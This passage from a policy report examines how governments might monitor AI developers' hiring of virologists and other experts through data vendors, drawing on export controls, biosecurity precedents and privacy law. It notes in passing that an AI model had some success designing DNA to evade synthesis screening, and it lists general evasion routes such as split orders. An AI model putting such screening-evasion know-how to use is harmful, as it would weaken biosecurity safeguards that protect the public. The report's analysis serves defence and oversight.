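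Britain and Australia also changed their laws. Britain's National Security Act 2023 widened the offences for passing protected information to a foreign power. Australia went further in 2024, and now requires many former defence staff to get permission before they work for a foreign military or government. Working without permission can carry a sentence of up to 20 years. Australian officials now need to prove only that a pilot took such a job without permission, even if they can't show that the pilot revealed a secret.

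### Export controls on what people know

The United States also controls the spread of knowledge before anyone has done harm with it, through three sets of export rules that cover explanations, training and advice.

| Rule | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed exports | Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States | A company in Texas shows an Iranian engineer how to make a controlled part |
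| Defence services | Helping foreigners to design, make, repair or use military equipment, including by training them | A retired pilot teaches a foreign air force to use a fighter |
| Controls on US persons | Supporting certain foreign weapons or military intelligence work, even without American goods or technology | An American engineer advises a foreign missile factory |

The State Department licenses defence services, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles the other two. Under the deemed export rule, showing someone a drawing or explaining a process counts as an export to that person's home country. An employer must apply for a licence before giving a foreign engineer access to a controlled process. BIS consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy, and can attach conditions, such as limits on what the engineer may see.

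A licence application is a much better warning than a job notice because the applicant has to name the people, the technology and the purpose before sharing the knowledge. Officials can also refuse the application. The controls on US persons can work quickly when companies want to comply. In October 2022, the United States extended them to cover support for advanced chip factories in China, and within days the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

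The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) counted 189,814 export licence applications decided in fiscal years 2018 to 2022, or about 38,000 a year. Of the total, 24,048 were for exports to China. Most licences concern goods, so these figures do not show how often companies apply to share knowledge.

The inspector general judged that BIS had handled the Chinese applications adequately. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, by a trade law firm, gives the basis for this. The auditors reviewed 76 of 17,801 approved applications and found none that broke the rules. If they picked the 76 at random, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be almost 4%, since:

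0.961⁷⁶ ≈ 5%

If 3.9% of approvals were wrong, or roughly 690, a sample of 76 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no mistakes. More importantly, an audit of applications misses companies that never applied.

It is also hard to know whether a company keeps to its licence. In 2002, GAO recommended that the government set up a programme to monitor compliance with the conditions on deemed export licences, starting with the riskiest, according to an excerpt published by USINFO (2002). These conditions are harder to check than the contents of a crate, because an inspector would have to find out what an engineer had seen on a screen or heard in a meeting.

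The US government has sometimes chosen to restrict the export of a technology without restricting its release to foreign nationals inside the country. Since October 2022, American companies have not needed a licence to release certain advanced computing and chip-making technology to Chinese nationals working in the United States. The exemption took effect on the same day as tough new limits on sending such technology to China.

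The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has grown but is still small for its workload. GAO found that it had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in 2013. It handles 38,000 applications a year, or about 65 per position, counting the positions of staff who investigate violations. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in calendar 2025. That total covers goods and software as well as knowledge, so it is not evidence that BIS often catches people who pass on what they know.

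Whether any of these rules covers a virologist's answers written for an AI model depends on what the answers contain and who receives them. As a warning system, licensing, like a reporting duty for data vendors, gives officials early and detailed information about companies that comply but almost none about those that don't.

### How AI data work compares

AI data work differs from the cases of the Soviet scientists, Project Raven and the pilots, mostly in ways that make it harder to monitor.

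| | Expert pool | Lawful demand for the skill | Employer | Physical trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet weapons scientists | 30,000–75,000 senior people | Civilian research, badly paid | A foreign state, through an agent | Travel, then missile tests |
| Project Raven | Former intelligence hackers | Large security industry | A foreign state, through a company | Moves to Abu Dhabi, hacked phones |
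| Military pilots | Former air force and navy pilots | Airlines and flying schools | A foreign military, through head-hunters | Travel, aircraft, training flights |
| AI data work | A few hundred to many thousands, depending on the task | Model testing, filters, ordinary research | An AI developer, through a vendor | Files and payments |

A small group of experts is easier to monitor only if someone has a list of its members. The agencies that employed the pilots and hackers had such lists, but the United States spent years paying Soviet weapons scientists and still did not know how many there were. Mercor accepts doctoral students for some sensitive biology work, so a list of leading virologists would leave out many of the people it hires. A government could track a much smaller group, such as people who have worked in its own biological defence laboratories, but a developer could probably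 avoid hiring from that group.

Lawful demand for the same skills is a problem in every case, since most former military pilots who teach people to fly are doing nothing wrong. The pilots' work was alarming because of who employed them. The same was true of Rubtsov's missile engineers and, to a large extent, of Project Raven, where American officials had originally licensed some of the work. Knowing who was really paying gave investigators most of the information they needed to decide whether to worry.

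Identifying the employer would be much less useful in AI. If a vendor's secret client for a virology project turned out to be OpenAI, a watcher would still have to find out what the tasks were for. Know-your-customer rules from export control work best when some customers are clearly forbidden, which is a reason to be careful about borrowing them for AI.

The largest difference may be that contractor work leaves no physical trace. Rubtsov's engineers had to go through an airport, where the police could stop them, and the pilots had to reach an airfield. A virologist can do her part of a project at home, and the vendor can send the result to the developer in seconds. Apart from her own account, the main evidence is the vendor's files and the payment to her bank.

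Hiring experts regularly might be a better model than border checks. A government institute that regularly hired virologists to test AI models would get to know many of the people whom vendors also approach, and some of them might mention an odd request. Like the ISTC's auditors, the institute would be unable to see what experts did outside the work it funded. But it would give them extra income and someone to call, and it would pay for safeguard work that developers need anyway.

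## Precedents in biosecurity

Biosecurity is a closer precedent than missiles or fighter jets because it involves some of the same experts that AI data vendors recruit. A virologist who writes tasks for a vendor may also need government approval to handle dangerous viruses, and may buy DNA from a company that checks her orders. Such checks have existed for years, but the clearest warnings of biological weapons work have come from accidents and defectors.

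### Vetting people who handle pathogens

The United States controls access to the most dangerous organisms and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin, through the Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory that wants any of them has to register, listing the organisms, the rooms, the people who will have access and the work they will do. Officials inspect the site before approving the application. The FBI also searches its records for anything that would legally bar one of those people from access, and each check is valid for three years. The FBI had an early backlog, with 3,855 applications for these checks waiting in November 2003, but about a year later it was routinely finishing them within 45 days.

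In its annual report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counts 8,902 approved people and 230 registered institutions. It granted 4,210 approvals during the year, including renewals, and refused 18 people, or about one in 235. Of the 18, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions for serious crimes, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had been formally judged mentally unfit. Four appealed, and all four lost.

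None of these reasons has much to do with an interest in weapons. A records check can find only people who already have a record, and the worst known case probably involved someone without one. In autumn 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory who had helped the FBI examine the spores. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

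If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker was a trusted insider. The FBI began its record checks only in 2003, but Ivins kept working with dangerous pathogens for years afterwards. A panel that reviewed his psychiatric history concluded that it should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance, and that the Army had never properly investigated it.

Even if vetting showed that a contracted virologist was completely trustworthy, the danger would still depend on what the developer does with her tasks. A 45-day check would also be far too slow for vendors that fill a project within days, although they could have their standing pools of experts approved in advance.

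The programme's information about the work is more useful. A laboratory must get approval before it starts a new line of research or changes an existing one, and officials approved 677 such requests in 2024, about three per institution. Officials therefore have a fairly current description of what each laboratory is trying to do. A few kinds of experiment need special permission, including making some pathogens resistant to drugs. A short list of sensitive projects like this need not create much paperwork, since only two requests in 2024 involved such experiments, and officials approved both.

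The public can also report concerns in confidence, but the two offices that take the reports have received no more than five a year since 2015. Contractors might report just as rarely, even with a good channel.

### Aum Shinrikyo's virologist

On 20 March 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital. Since 1990 it had also tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, apparently without making anyone ill. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed the cult's chemical and biological programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), mainly from interviews with former members, some of them on death row.

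Seiichi Endo led the biological work. He had been a graduate student at Kyoto University's centre for virus research, where he did genetic research related to AIDS. He joined the cult in 1987 and became a monk the next year. Other leaders included a physician, a physicist who had worked for a steel company and a chemist with a master's degree. Many followers came from universities where the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara, had lectured.

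Endo's recruitment came long before the attacks, but it would have been a poor warning. When he joined in 1987, Aum was a religious movement built around yoga and meditation, and its biological weapons programme did not begin until 1990. By the end of 1989 it had about 4,000 followers, 390 of whom had become monks or nuns. Someone who noticed a virologist among them and investigated in 1987 would have found no weapons project, and would have had no obvious reason to look again three years later.

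The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) gives a different account, in which the cult "actively recruited scientists and technical experts" to develop weapons. Its staff wrote this seven months after the attack, when, as far as they knew, no American official had questioned the defendants. Danzig and colleagues, who did question several of them, found that Aum usually chose the most suitable person from among followers it already trusted. A terrorist group could not search widely and advertise as a government or company could. In at least one exception, a leader tried and failed to hire a Russian chemical engineer with experience making sarin.

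Relying on insiders kept Aum's programme secret but made it less effective. Endo was trained to work with viruses, and the cult put him in charge of growing bacteria. He owed his rank largely to his religious standing and his success at raising money, so he kept his post when the work failed. At the launch of the study's first edition, Danzig said that such work takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). A developer that used only its own staff instead of vendors might also end up with the wrong specialists, though it would have a much larger pool of capable people than Aum had.

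### Why no alarm followed

The Japanese police had much better evidence of the danger than the cult's membership. In November 1989, Aum members murdered a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and baby son, and left an Aum badge in the home. In 1993, neighbours of a cult building complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling from the air. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 attack. Also in 1993, Australian customs officers found chemicals in cult members' luggage, including hydrochloric acid in bottles labelled as hand soap. A court fined Endo and the physician, and the travelling party bought more chemicals locally.

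Danzig and colleagues partly blame the low priority Japan gave to terrorism at the time, the wide freedom religious organisations enjoyed, and the fragmented police. American agencies did no better, and a senior law enforcement official told Senate staff that the cult's members "weren't on our radar screen".

Knowing who had joined the group might have helped the police. With no other information, an officer who had a bag of foul-smelling slime had little reason to suspect a weapon. If the officer had known that a virologist was running laboratories for the group, sending the slime for testing would have been an obvious step. Recruitment records may be most useful as background for judging other evidence.

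Even then, a partial view could have been misleading. Danzig and colleagues note that an informer who saw only Aum's search for uranium would have thought the group eccentric and basically harmless, while one who saw only its chemical programme would have thought it formidable. They advise governments to expect less from intelligence on such groups, because they had to correct their own account between editions despite years of work and cooperative witnesses.

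Aum's caution about suppliers and an unrelated police investigation both held back its weapons programme. Bleek writes that the cult avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate collections, presumably for fear that investigators could trace the order. It dug up soil in the hope of finding botulinum bacteria, and later obtained a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. In 1990, when police who knew nothing about the weapons arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. The cult's reaction is some support for sending a developer an early letter of inquiry, even on weak evidence, if the developer has something to hide.

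### Biopreparat and the annual declarations

The Soviet Union hid a far larger recruitment effort behind ordinary science. It set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, supposedly to develop vaccines and drugs, and the organisation eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of its work was on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had promised to give up when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention.

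Western governments had grounds for suspicion. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, but American officials suspected a nearby military laboratory, and Russia's president admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. Intelligence agencies also watched several military sites from satellites. They knew much less about Biopreparat, whose institutes looked civilian and had good reasons to employ microbiologists. They learned the scale of its work only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, gave American officials a fuller account after he emigrated in 1992.

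For about 15 years, the Soviet Union recruited very large numbers of biologists for weapons work without foreign governments understanding what most of them were hired to do. The Sverdlovsk outbreak pointed to a military laboratory, but foreign governments learned what the civilian institutes were doing only when an insider told them. An AI developer has equally good reasons to hire biologists and would need far fewer of them.

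Since 1987, members of the treaty have been asked to exchange information every year. They declare their highest-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories and biological defence programmes. For each main defence facility, members are asked for the number of staff, how many are scientists or technicians, which disciplines they work in and how many are contractors. A recruitment monitor would want very similar information.

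But nobody checks the declarations. Only about half of the members have sent them in recent years, and some don't make theirs public. The Soviet Union took part from the start while Biopreparat was still developing weapons, and a country that lies about its laboratories could also lie about who works in them.

Declarations are more useful for clearing up honest misunderstandings. AI developers could publish a similar table each year, showing how many biologists, chemists and exploit writers they paid and how many worked on training, testing or safeguards. Anthropic's many openings for misuse specialists would then look less alarming. Outsiders could compare the table with vendors' records and job notices, whereas they had nothing to compare the Soviet declarations with for most of Biopreparat.

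### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order already do something similar to what a data vendor would have to do. A researcher sends a genetic sequence over the internet and receives the DNA by post. A careful company screens the order in four steps:

1. It checks who the customer is, whether the institution exists and whether the customer has a plausible use for the DNA.
2. Software compares the sequence with those of listed pathogens and toxins.
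3. If there is a match, a trained reviewer judges whether the DNA could help someone cause harm, and may ask the customer to explain the order.
4. The company fills the order or refuses it, and can report a suspicious one to the FBI.

Many of the largest companies screen voluntarily. The US government has relied mainly on guidance and on conditions on research funding. A White House framework published in April 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, days after this requirement was due to begin, an executive order called for a revised or new framework within 90 days, but none was issued by that deadline.

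Most matches are harmless. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, and people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests have good reasons to order parts of dangerous ones. But someone with scientific training has to review the doubtful cases. The review costs money and delays the order, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver sooner.

Screening also misses some dangerous orders. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 supplied them. A buyer can also split an order among several companies so that none sees the whole, or make short pieces of DNA on a benchtop machine instead of ordering them. An AI model can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the listed one. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus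 5 had some success at designing DNA to evade screening.

Data vendors would face similar gaps, since a developer can split its orders between vendors or use its own staff. The US government's AI plan of July 2025 proposed a way for DNA synthesis companies to share information about suspicious customers. Data vendors could share information about sensitive orders too, though probably through a neutral body that kept developers' plans confidential.

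The most useful practice to borrow is having the company examine the product. A vendor holds the finished tasks and rubrics, so it could have software search them for dangerous subjects and pass the matches to a specialist. This would catch a misleading description of an order, and it would work even if the vendor drew its experts from a standing pool without advertising. It would also strengthen the know-your-customer duties that Dagher proposes for vendors, which depend heavily on what the buyer says.

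However, a DNA company learns more from a match than a vendor would. DNA from a dangerous virus is the same physical ingredient whatever the buyer says about it, but a virology question can have a harmless or a dangerous purpose. DNA companies can also compare orders with public databases of pathogen genes, while a vendor would have to build a collection of dangerous tasks to train its software and keep that collection secure.

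### Controlling the data

Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford, Fordham and RAND want to control the biological data that AI models learn from. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) sorts such data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what a model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
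| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with a log of each use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Proof of identity and credentials |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause illness or resist immunity and drugs | Approval of the particular use |
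| 4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Screening in advance |

For levels 3 and 4, researchers would work inside a secure computing system. They would send their program to the data, and only checked results could leave. If they trained a model on especially hazardous data, the model would have to stay inside as well.

The rules would cover only newly created data. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write rules that bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Scientists would classify their data before collecting any, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal the committee's decision. The controls would lift for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

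More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on early safety rules for genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that some developers of biological models already leave out virus data voluntarily, but that others can add it later if it is online. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, one of the proposal's lead authors, told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky.

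The main scientific objection, which Bloomfield and colleagues raise themselves, is that a model may not need data on what a virus does, such as how well a variant escapes antibodies, to learn the most dangerous skills. Experiments that removed virus data from training support part of their assumption that it does, but some models already predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. If models can generalise that far, the higher levels would protect the wrong data. Restricting only new data also leaves a serious gap, since a developer could still use everything published so far. But it may be the only practical choice, because nobody can recall files that thousands of people have copied.

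Other objections concern the burden on science. The US National Institutes of Health already controls access to people's genetic data, and its committees can take months to decide on requests. A secure system large enough to train AI models would be expensive. The rules would also need support from every country with major biological laboratories. Axios notes that the Trump administration is pushing for rapid AI development.

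The proposal would not cover most of what data vendors sell. Pannu told Axios that the concern is models trained on DNA rather than off-the-shelf chatbots. The examples in its five levels are sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements. A virologist's written explanation of why an experiment keeps failing would probably be level 0, even though unwritten practical knowledge may be what a general model most lacks. The rules could, however, cover a vendor that paid a laboratory for new measurements.

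### What a data vendor could borrow

Much of biosecurity depends on having something physical to find. Laboratories can detect missing material by checking their freezers against an inventory. In 2024, the Select Agent Program notified the FBI of 14 security matters, nine of them about missing material. Most of those nine turned out to be record-keeping errors, and there were no thefts. An inventory check would not reveal that someone had copied a set of virology tasks, because the original would still be there. Officials also cannot detain a file as they can a shipment of pathogens, and a data project has no physical leak like the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk. The nearest equivalent is a model doing unexpectedly well on a test, which happens only after the training has worked.

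Methods based on describing and checking the work transfer much better. A vendor could register the purpose of each sensitive project and get approval for changes, as laboratories do. It could also screen finished tasks, as DNA companies screen sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hiding identifiers in biological data so that investigators can trace a leak. A vendor could similarly vary the wording of written tasks slightly for each customer to identify whose copy had leaked, although a developer could remove these differences by having a model rewrite the text.

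The secure computing system may be the most valuable thing to copy, because it could separate testing from training. A government institute could keep the most sensitive virology questions, answers and rubrics on its own computers. A developer would submit its model and get back only a score, so it could not train the model on the expert answers. Virologists who wrote for the institute would know their work was for testing. If a developer still ordered similar tasks and insisted on holding them itself, the order would deserve a closer look, though the tasks might be for a filter. Developers would have to trust the institute with an unreleased model, and the institute would have to run tests quickly enough that developers had no good reason to build their own.

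## Legal limits on monitoring recruitment

A government could read public recruitment notices, make companies hand over their records, or restrict the experts' work itself. Each step is legally harder than the one before. In the United States, anyone may read the notices, and Congress could probably require vendors to report sensitive orders. But a ban on writing virology tasks for an American developer could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

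### Copying public notices

Using a program to copy notices every day raises legal questions. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer "without authorization". The leading case on public web pages involved something close to recruitment monitoring. A company called hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to leave their jobs.

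In 2017, LinkedIn ordered hiQ to stop copying its public pages, and hiQ sued. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that copying a public page is probably not unauthorised access, because viewing it doesn't require a password. But this was a preliminary ruling, and the court warned that website owners might have other claims, such as breach of contract, copyright infringement or trespass.

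hiQ soon ran into one of them. In October 2022, the trial court found that LinkedIn's user agreement validly prohibited scraping (automated copying) and fake accounts. Under hiQ Labs and LinkedIn's *Stipulation and Proposed Consent Judgment* (2022), hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn, whether logged in or not. It also conceded that LinkedIn could establish liability under the hacking law, partly because hiQ had used fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. These concessions don't bind other courts, as the law firm ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) points out.

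The same trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, later ruled against Meta in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024). Meta had sued Bright Data, which sells data scraped from Facebook and Instagram. The judge found no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in, and rejected Meta's contract claim. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the judge also held that a CAPTCHA, a test that blocks automated visitors, does not make public information private.

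Website owners have since turned to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. In July 2026, two federal judges issued differing rulings, neither of them final, in cases against SerpApi, a company whose software imitates human visitors to collect Google's search results. The Next Web's *Google scraped the web to build itself* reports that a California judge dismissed Google's case on 20 July because plain search results are facts, not copyrighted works. Less than two weeks later, a New York judge let most of Reddit's copyright-law claims against SerpApi proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that excerpts of several sentences from Reddit posts can be copyrighted, and that an anti-bot barrier can be protected even if people can read the text freely.

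For copyright purposes, a job notice is more like a Reddit post than a list of search results. The pay rate is an unprotected fact, but several paragraphs describing the work are probably original enough to be protected. A private watchdog can copy notices from a vendor's open website with little risk under hacking and copyright law, as long as it does not log in. If a job site uses a CAPTCHA, the watchdog should have a person read the notices or ask the site for permission. The government has more freedom because both laws exempt certain authorised investigations and intelligence work.

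European law also protects the investment that goes into building a database. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered a search engine that copied adverts from a Latvian job site, CV-Online. The court ruled that such copying is unlawful only if it threatens the site's chance of recovering its investment. A watchdog that counts virology adverts without offering them to job seekers would be unlikely to pose that threat.

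### Keeping files on experts

The law is stricter about records of named people. Mercor's notices don't name the experts who answer them, but a monitor would be keeping such records if it also collected public profiles to find virologists who mention working for a data vendor.

The United States has no general federal privacy law that would stop a private watchdog from monitoring recruitment, though some states have their own rules. Federal agencies are more restricted under the Privacy Act of 1974. An agency that looks up its files by a person's name must publish a description of them. It generally may not record how citizens and permanent residents use their First Amendment rights, which could include writing about science for pay. An agency that filed recruitment notices by vendor and subject would mostly avoid these rules.

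Intelligence agencies have additional rules for data they buy. The ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), from the office that oversees the agencies, has a stricter set of safeguards for "sensitive" datasets. These include purchased datasets with a substantial amount of identifying information about Americans, and those with more than a trivial amount of data that reveals people's affiliations or helps to predict what they will do. An agency would want a database of virologists for exactly those reasons. Before buying one, it would have to:

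- show that the data served an authorised purpose and that it had the legal authority to collect them
- weigh the privacy risks and consider whether it could manage with the names masked
- get approval from its head or a senior delegate.

Newspapers, published works and public records are exempt from the stricter rules, so a collection of public job notices would probably be too. But an intelligence agency would still need a valid mission. It could more easily justify watching an American vendor that recruits for a Chinese developer than one that recruits for OpenAI. The U.S. Space Force (2026) was still applying the framework this year, although ODNI's *Policies* page describes the agencies' policies as under review.

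The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data even when they are public. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The draft is about companies that scrape data to train AI models, so it applies to a recruitment monitor only by analogy, but it indicates how regulators think about large-scale copying.

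Making personal data public does not amount to consenting to scraping, according to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026). A private watchdog would therefore probably have to rely on "legitimate interest" under the GDPR. It would have to show that it had a lawful purpose, that it needed the personal data to achieve it, and that the experts' interests did not outweigh its own. The German law firm SKW Schwarz lists factors to consider when weighing those interests, including people's reasonable expectations and whether feeling watched might change their behaviour. A virologist who posts her CV to find work is unlikely to expect a watchdog to record her as possibly helping to train AI on weapons.

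The watchdog might not have to notify every expert individually if that would take disproportionate effort. But Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* notes that companies in this position must still publish a detailed privacy notice and let people exercise their rights, including by opting out before their data is collected. Moving the watchdog to Washington would not necessarily exempt it, because the GDPR also applies to organisations outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU.

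A European government department could not rely on legitimate interest for its official work and would need a basis in law. National security work is largely outside the GDPR, so intelligence agencies follow national rules. Britain kept a similar data protection law after leaving the EU. A monitor can count notices and see which skills they list without collecting names, which avoids most of the difficulty in all these places.

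### Making vendors hand over records

The Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches, limits how the US government can inspect a vendor's records. Los Angeles once required hotels to record their guests' names, cars and payment methods, and to show the register to any police officer who asked. A hotel operator who refused could go to jail for six months. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment.

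The narrow ruling did not affect the duty to keep the register, and the city could still get the records with an administrative subpoena, a written demand that an agency can issue without first showing probable cause. In 2002 the Justice Department counted about 335 federal powers to issue such subpoenas.

The Court has allowed looser inspections in only four industries, all with a long history of close regulation: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Data vendors have no such history, so an inspector could not walk into Mercor's office and demand its virology orders on the spot. Congress could, however, require Mercor to keep records of those orders and produce them in response to a subpoena, which the company could challenge.

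Requiring companies to submit short summaries of sensitive orders would also have good precedent. In 1974, the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks report large cash transactions to the government. Contractors would probably have little power to object to a subpoena for recruitment records, because courts usually treat such records as the company's own.

Vendors would have a stronger concern about confidentiality. The Freedom of Information Act gives the public access to federal records, with exceptions for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*, some courts define trade secrets narrowly, covering the production process but not business details such as prices and sales volumes. Under that definition, a report that OpenAI had ordered 300 virology tasks would probably not be a trade secret, though it could still be confidential commercial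 information.

The exceptions allow agencies to withhold records but do not require them to (Congressional Research Service, 2020). A separate law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. Vendors would still want more certainty, so a new reporting law should forbid the agency to release individual reports, though it could publish yearly totals.

### Who can demand information now

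The US government briefly required reports that might have revealed expert recruitment. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry towards national defence, to require them from companies developing very powerful AI models. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their current and planned training activities, who held the finished models, and the results of safety tests, including tests related to biological weapons.

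The duty covered plans, so an official could have asked a developer what it intended to teach its next model. But it applied to developers and owners of large computing clusters, not data vendors, and did not specifically require them to report whom they were hiring. In September 2024, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, proposed collecting the information every quarter. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

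Revoking Biden's order ended the reporting duty but did not repeal the Act. A future president could try the same approach, as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant powers. Critics of the order argued that the Act was meant to secure military supplies and that using it to oversee commercial AI went too far. A court might agree, so a new statute would be legally safer.

The Federal Trade Commission can also order companies, including data vendors, to answer detailed questions about their business, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024, it used this power to ask Anthropic, OpenAI and three larger technology companies about their investments and partnerships. It could ask the main data vendors how many biology and exploit-writing tasks they sell, and to whom. However, studies based on such orders are usually slow and happen only once, and the commission's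 job is to protect consumers and competition. The orders could help it estimate how much sensitive recruitment there is, but not monitor it continuously.

Two California laws that took effect in January 2026 require some disclosure. One requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The other requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data, including where the data came from and whether they bought any of it. The description need not identify a set of virology tasks, and the developer can wait to publish it until the model is made available, which is too late for an early warning. xAI challenged this second law in court, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. A New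 York law on safety plans and incident reports for advanced AI is due to take effect in January 2027.

In Europe, the AI Act gives officials a more direct way to ask developers about their training data. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation and provide it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. It must cover the type and origin of the training data, and how the company obtained and selected them. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which may be before training ends. The AI Office could then ask whether the training data included tasks from virologists, though a developer could dispute how much it had to provide before offering the model in Europe.

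The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. When the Commission proposed the 2026 amendment to the Act, it mainly sought to delay rules for high-risk uses of AI, and did not propose removing its power to request this documentation. But the documentation duty applies to developers, so the AI Office could not use it to demand Mercor's customer records.

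Britain has no similar reporting duty for AI developers or data vendors. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. Ministers can demand information about investments in sensitive companies, including some AI companies, but they cannot demand regular lists of the training tasks those companies buy.

### Protection for experts who speak up

California's safety law protects whistleblowers only if they are employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. A virologist who writes tasks for a few hours a week through Mercor would usually not qualify, because she does not work directly for the developer and managing its risks is not her job.

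New York's AI law adds no protection for whistleblowers, but the state's general whistleblower law is better suited to expert contractors. It covers individual independent contractors and applies when they reasonably believe that an activity seriously endangers public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. The contractor usually must try to warn the company before going to a public body. The law does not help most of Mercor's contractors, who work outside New York.

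Federal law lets contractors disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence, but solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An expert who reported a lawful order for virology tasks would take a legal risk, even if she was right to worry. A domestic reporting scheme should therefore protect anyone who in good faith describes a listed kind of project to the responsible agency, whether or not anyone has broken the law. It should also cancel any contract term that forbids such a report.

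EU whistleblower rules cover self-employed people and those who work for a company's suppliers, but they mainly protect people who report breaches of the law. Since August 2026, these have included breaches of the AI Act. British law protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, without requiring them to show that it is illegal, but it usually does not cover genuinely self-employed contractors.

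### Whether export controls apply to expert-written data

US export controls apply to a virologist's work only if it contains controlled information and the information goes abroad or to a foreign national. The rules exclude most published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish, so they usually wouldn't cover a task in which a model summarises journal articles. An unpublished method for producing a listed pathogen might need a licence if the vendor sent it to a customer in China, or if a foreign engineer at an American developer could open it.

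If the virologist, the vendor's staff and everyone who sees the task are US persons in the United States, the project needs no export licence, and BIS may never hear about it.

The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without government help. A physicist could therefore break the law by writing a sufficiently detailed task for an American company. No such rule covers biology. A federal criminal law forbids teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to be used in a violent crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. A virologist working for a developer would rarely meet either condition.

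### Why the Justice Department's data rule does not apply

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the rule Dagher wants to extend, does not cover most AI training data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sensitive personal data* (2025), section 202.249 of the rule, lists the personal data covered: personal identifiers, precise locations, biometric identifiers, health and financial data, and human genetic and similar biological data. It excludes trade secrets that do not relate to an individual.

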